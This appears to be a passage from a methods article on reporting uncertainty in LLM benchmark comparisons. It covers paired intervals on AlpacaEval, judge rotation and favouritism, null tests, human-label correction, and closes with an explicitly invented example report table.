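Greedy decoding removes the second term, which is roughly why Haldar and colleagues chose it, but it can increase the first. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, *V*_prompt is 1/12 and *V*_answer is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. With greedy decoding, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so *V*_answer is zero but *V*_prompt rises to 1/4. The total for one answer per question is unchanged, and drawing more answers can no longer reduce it. Greedy decoding can also shift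 the score itself. If the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% with greedy decoding.

### A paired interval over 805 prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the calculation should use the difference *d* between their scores on each prompt:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

This helps because prompts that are hard for the old model tend to be hard for the new one, and subtraction removes the shared difficulty.

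In an invented example, the old model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval is 30% and the new model's is 33%. Each model's scores have a standard deviation of 42 points across the 805 prompts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.5. Each win rate then has a standard error of 42/√805 = 1.48 points. If we treat the two win rates as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.48 × √2 = 2.09 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from −1.1 to 7.1 points. A paired calculation on the same verdicts uses the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences, which is 42 × √(2 − 2 × 0.5) = 42 points. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.48 points, and the interval runs from 0.1 to 5.9 points, which just excludes zero.

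Tsai and colleagues recognise that comparing models on shared prompts calls for a paired analysis, but they did not do one. They treated the raw win rates of their trained 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 70-billion-parameter version as independent, and found a gap of 8.3 points, or 3.4 standard errors. If the two models' results on the same prompts had a correlation of 0.5, the same gap would be 4.8 standard errors.

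Drawing more answers per prompt narrows the interval further. Song and colleagues measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.88 points, which implies that scores for different answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 25 points (0.88 × √805). Sampling noise from two such models would contribute 2 × 25² = 1,250 to the variance of the differences. That variance is 42² = 1,764 in the example, so sampling noise makes up about 70% of the variance that remains after pairing.

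| Answers per prompt from each model | Standard error | 95% interval for the 3-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.48 | 0.1 to 5.9 |
| 2 | 1.19 | 0.7 to 5.3 |
| 4 | 1.01 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 1.2 to 4.8 |
| unlimited | 0.80 | 1.4 to 4.6 |

Four answers per prompt capture most of the benefit, but the analyst has to average them within each prompt before calculating the margin of error. Treating all 3,220 pairs of answers as independent would give a margin of about 1.5 points instead of 2.0. Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired and repeated answers, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired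 calculation to more than two models.

AlpacaEval computes the length-controlled win rate with a regression, and the error it prints beside the rate is not a sampling error. A bootstrap gives a usable interval for the difference between two models. The analyst draws 805 prompts at random with replacement, refits the regression for both models on those same prompts, and subtracts one length-controlled win rate from the other. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval.

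All these intervals describe two particular sets of weights. Tsai and colleagues trained each configuration once and say they don't know how much results would vary between training runs. Supporting a claim that one training method beats another requires several runs of each.

### Uncertainty over judges

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer MT-Bench and grade one another's answers on a ten-point scale. Its estimates imply that when one judge grades one answer per prompt, GPT-5.2's average grade has a standard error of 0.58 from the choice of judge, 0.09 from the choice of prompts and 0.03 from the sampling of answers.

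Much of that 0.58 is leniency, which cancels when the same judge grades both models. Favouritism does not cancel. The published grades give these differences between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Judge | GPT-5.2's grade minus Claude Sonnet 4.6's |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.03 |

GPT-5.2 leads by 0.10 on average, but without its own verdict it trails by 0.06.

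Zhu and colleagues propose shuffling the prompts and assigning the judges in rotation, so that each grades an equal share. This takes no more calls than using a single judge. In their simulated leaderboards with five verdicts per prompt, the top model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of trials with one judge throughout, 33% with a random judge for each answer, 27% when all five judges graded one answer, and 20% with rotation.

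Rotation only estimates the panel's average score with fewer judge calls. If all five judges favor long answers, the average will too, and GPT-5.2's generous scoring of its own answers still counts for a fifth of the result. In a before-and-after comparison, the same judge should score both models on each prompt so that its leniency cancels. It would also be sensible to exclude any judge that rated the training data.

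### Null tests

A null test checks that an evaluation finds no difference where none exists. Usami and colleagues gave judges two identical answers and counted how often the judges preferred one. Two Qwen judges never did in 102 tasks, under either of two prompts.

A judge can pass the test with identical answers by calling every pair a tie, so Usami and colleagues also tested the judges on pairs with a known better answer. Qwen2.5-32B chose the better answer 82% of the time under a neutral prompt but only 59% of the time under a stricter prompt, even though it still passed the identical-answer test under the stricter prompt.

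Identical answers may also be too easy a test for a judge. In a smaller exploratory experiment, Llama-3.1-8B called all 40 pairs of identical non-blank answers a tie. Given 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, it picked a winner every time. In 58 of the 60, it chose whichever answer was in a particular position. Usami and colleagues left such pairs out of their main benchmark study because nobody had independently checked that the answers were equally good.

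*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* runs a null test of its whole procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. A team writing an alignment paper could generate two sets of answers from the old weights with the same settings and analyse them as if they came from different models. If the 95% intervals are correct, they should exclude zero in only about one such test in twenty. Running the old weights again under a second decoding setting would measure how much decoding changes the score.

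### Checking the judge against human labels

Correcting a judge's win rate with a sample of human labels adds uncertainty. In one example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, getting a 95% interval ten points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so an interval three points wide would take about 2,200. In the paper's test on Chatbot Arena votes, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

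Simply counting the human labels may be better. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, its corrected scores can be more precise than the labels alone only if both are at least 85%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the general form of this condition, though GPT-4.1 mini did on AlpacaEval data.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that using one labelled sample to correct the judge's scores for two models can reverse their ranking. The judge's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is the number of points its score moves when true quality moves by one point. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 when judging answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, a shared correction gave a confident lead to the less accurate model. Fiedler recommends estimating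 *J* separately for each model and reporting both values with the difference between them.

A labelled sample is therefore good for detecting a badly biased judge, but it must be large to confirm a lead of two or three points.

### Saved records, checklists and current practice

JudgeArena automates much of the record-keeping. Each run saves the exact command, all settings including defaults, the software versions, and counts of answers that reached a limit. It also saves hashes of the judge's prompts and the list of test prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so a different hash shows that the text has changed.

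The saved file describes one run and omits the runs a team discarded, so it can't show whether tuning was equal. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that a team could tune the judge to favour its own method, and they supply a default configuration to discourage this. The settings table for their case study lists token limits and reasoning budgets but no temperature.

Their comparison of six tools found that Lighteval and Evalchemy also save run metadata, while the original software for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench does not. A submission checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) has an item where authors state which sources of variation their error bars cover and how they calculated the bars. Authors could complete that item without stating the sampling temperature.

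Confidence intervals are well established for human votes. Miller credits Chatbot Arena with popularising them, and LMArena includes the calculation in its public ranking code. Meta also gave intervals for several benchmarks in its Llama 3 report, but Miller thinks the ones for reading tests are too narrow because groups of questions share a passage. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models at temperature 1 for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and released every output and score, so others can do the paired calculations.

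Papers on preference optimisation follow some of these rules. Tsai and colleagues state their settings, rerun competing methods, and warn readers not to make much of gaps of a few points. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) present a DPO variant for unreliable preference labels. They give every method the same amount of training and check some results with a second judge. The methods may still not be equally tuned, because PLC-DPO adds four settings to choose. Their main table marks the best score in bold but gives no intervals. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, PLC-DPO leads the next method by 59.38% to 58.75%. With 80 prompts, changing one loss to a tie would account for that gap.

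### Cost, hosted models and reasoning effort

Most of these rules add little cost. Judging four answers per prompt from each of two models, in both orders, takes 12,880 verdicts on AlpacaEval. Lushtaku and colleagues put the price of Gemma 4 31B as a judge at $0.25 per thousand verdicts, so the judging would cost about $3. Generating the answers costs extra, but far less than training the models.

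The objection is stronger for retraining competing methods and repeating training runs. A team that can't afford to retrain a competing method can often download the released weights and evaluate them with its own decoding settings. If it can't do that either, it should mark the score as copied.

Decoding settings are harder to report for hosted models, because a provider may hide or fix them and can change the model without notice. This affects the judge and the baseline more often than the models under test, since researchers who train open-weight models usually control how those models generate text. A judge with hidden settings is tolerable if it scores both models during the same period. The paper should give the hosted model's identifier, the dates it was used and every setting the team could choose. Publishing the models' answers lets others score them again after the provider retires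 the judge.

If the tested models are hosted, running both on the provider's default settings doesn't guarantee equal decoding, because the defaults may differ between models. The comparison then supports a claim about the two products but not about their training.

With reasoning models, the user may choose an effort level instead of a temperature. Effort should be treated like any other decoding setting when attributing a score gain, and the same label can mean different amounts of computation for two models. Training may also lengthen a model's reasoning at the same effort level, in which case the extra reasoning is a mediator, as longer answers are. A paper should therefore report both the effort level and the average number of reasoning tokens, and ideally plot the score against the tokens used. It should also say whether the judge saw the reasoning. Lushtaku and colleagues removed it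 before judging.

### An invented example of a minimal report

This report's details and results are all invented. It continues the example above, comparing a new training method with DPO, which produced the old model. The results would support a claim that the new weights score higher under this judge with sampling, but not that the method generally beats DPO, because the team trained each model only once.

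| Item | DPO | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model and training | the same 8-billion-parameter model, one run | the same model, one run |
| Source of scores | rerun by the team | run by the team |
| Training settings tried | 6, chosen on 200 separate prompts | 6, chosen on the same 200 prompts |
| Model versions scored on the test prompts | 1 | 1 |
| Main decoding setting | temperature 0.7, then top-p 0.95; no repetition penalty or system prompt | the same |
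| Length limit; answers cut off | 4,096 tokens; 0.4% | 4,096 tokens; 0.9% |
| Answers per prompt | 4, all scored, no selection | 4, all scored, no selection |
| Mean length | 1,910 characters | 2,060 characters |
| Raw win rate | 30.0% | 33.0% |
| Length-controlled win rate | 29.1% | 31.2% |
| Raw win rate, greedy decoding | 30.8% | 32.9% |

| Comparison or check | Result |
|---|---|
| Test prompts and baseline | 805 AlpacaEval prompts; stored GPT-4 Turbo answers |
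| Judge | Gemma 4 31B, temperature 0, both answer orders; prompt and software versions published |
| Raw gain, paired 95% interval | +3.0 points (1.0 to 5.0) |
| Length-controlled gain, bootstrap 95% interval | +2.1 points (0.2 to 4.0) |
| Raw gain with greedy decoding, paired 95% interval | +2.1 points (−0.8 to 5.0) |
| Null test: two of the DPO model's answers per prompt against its other two | +0.4 points (−1.3 to 2.1) |
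| Released files | all answers, verdicts and per-prompt scores |
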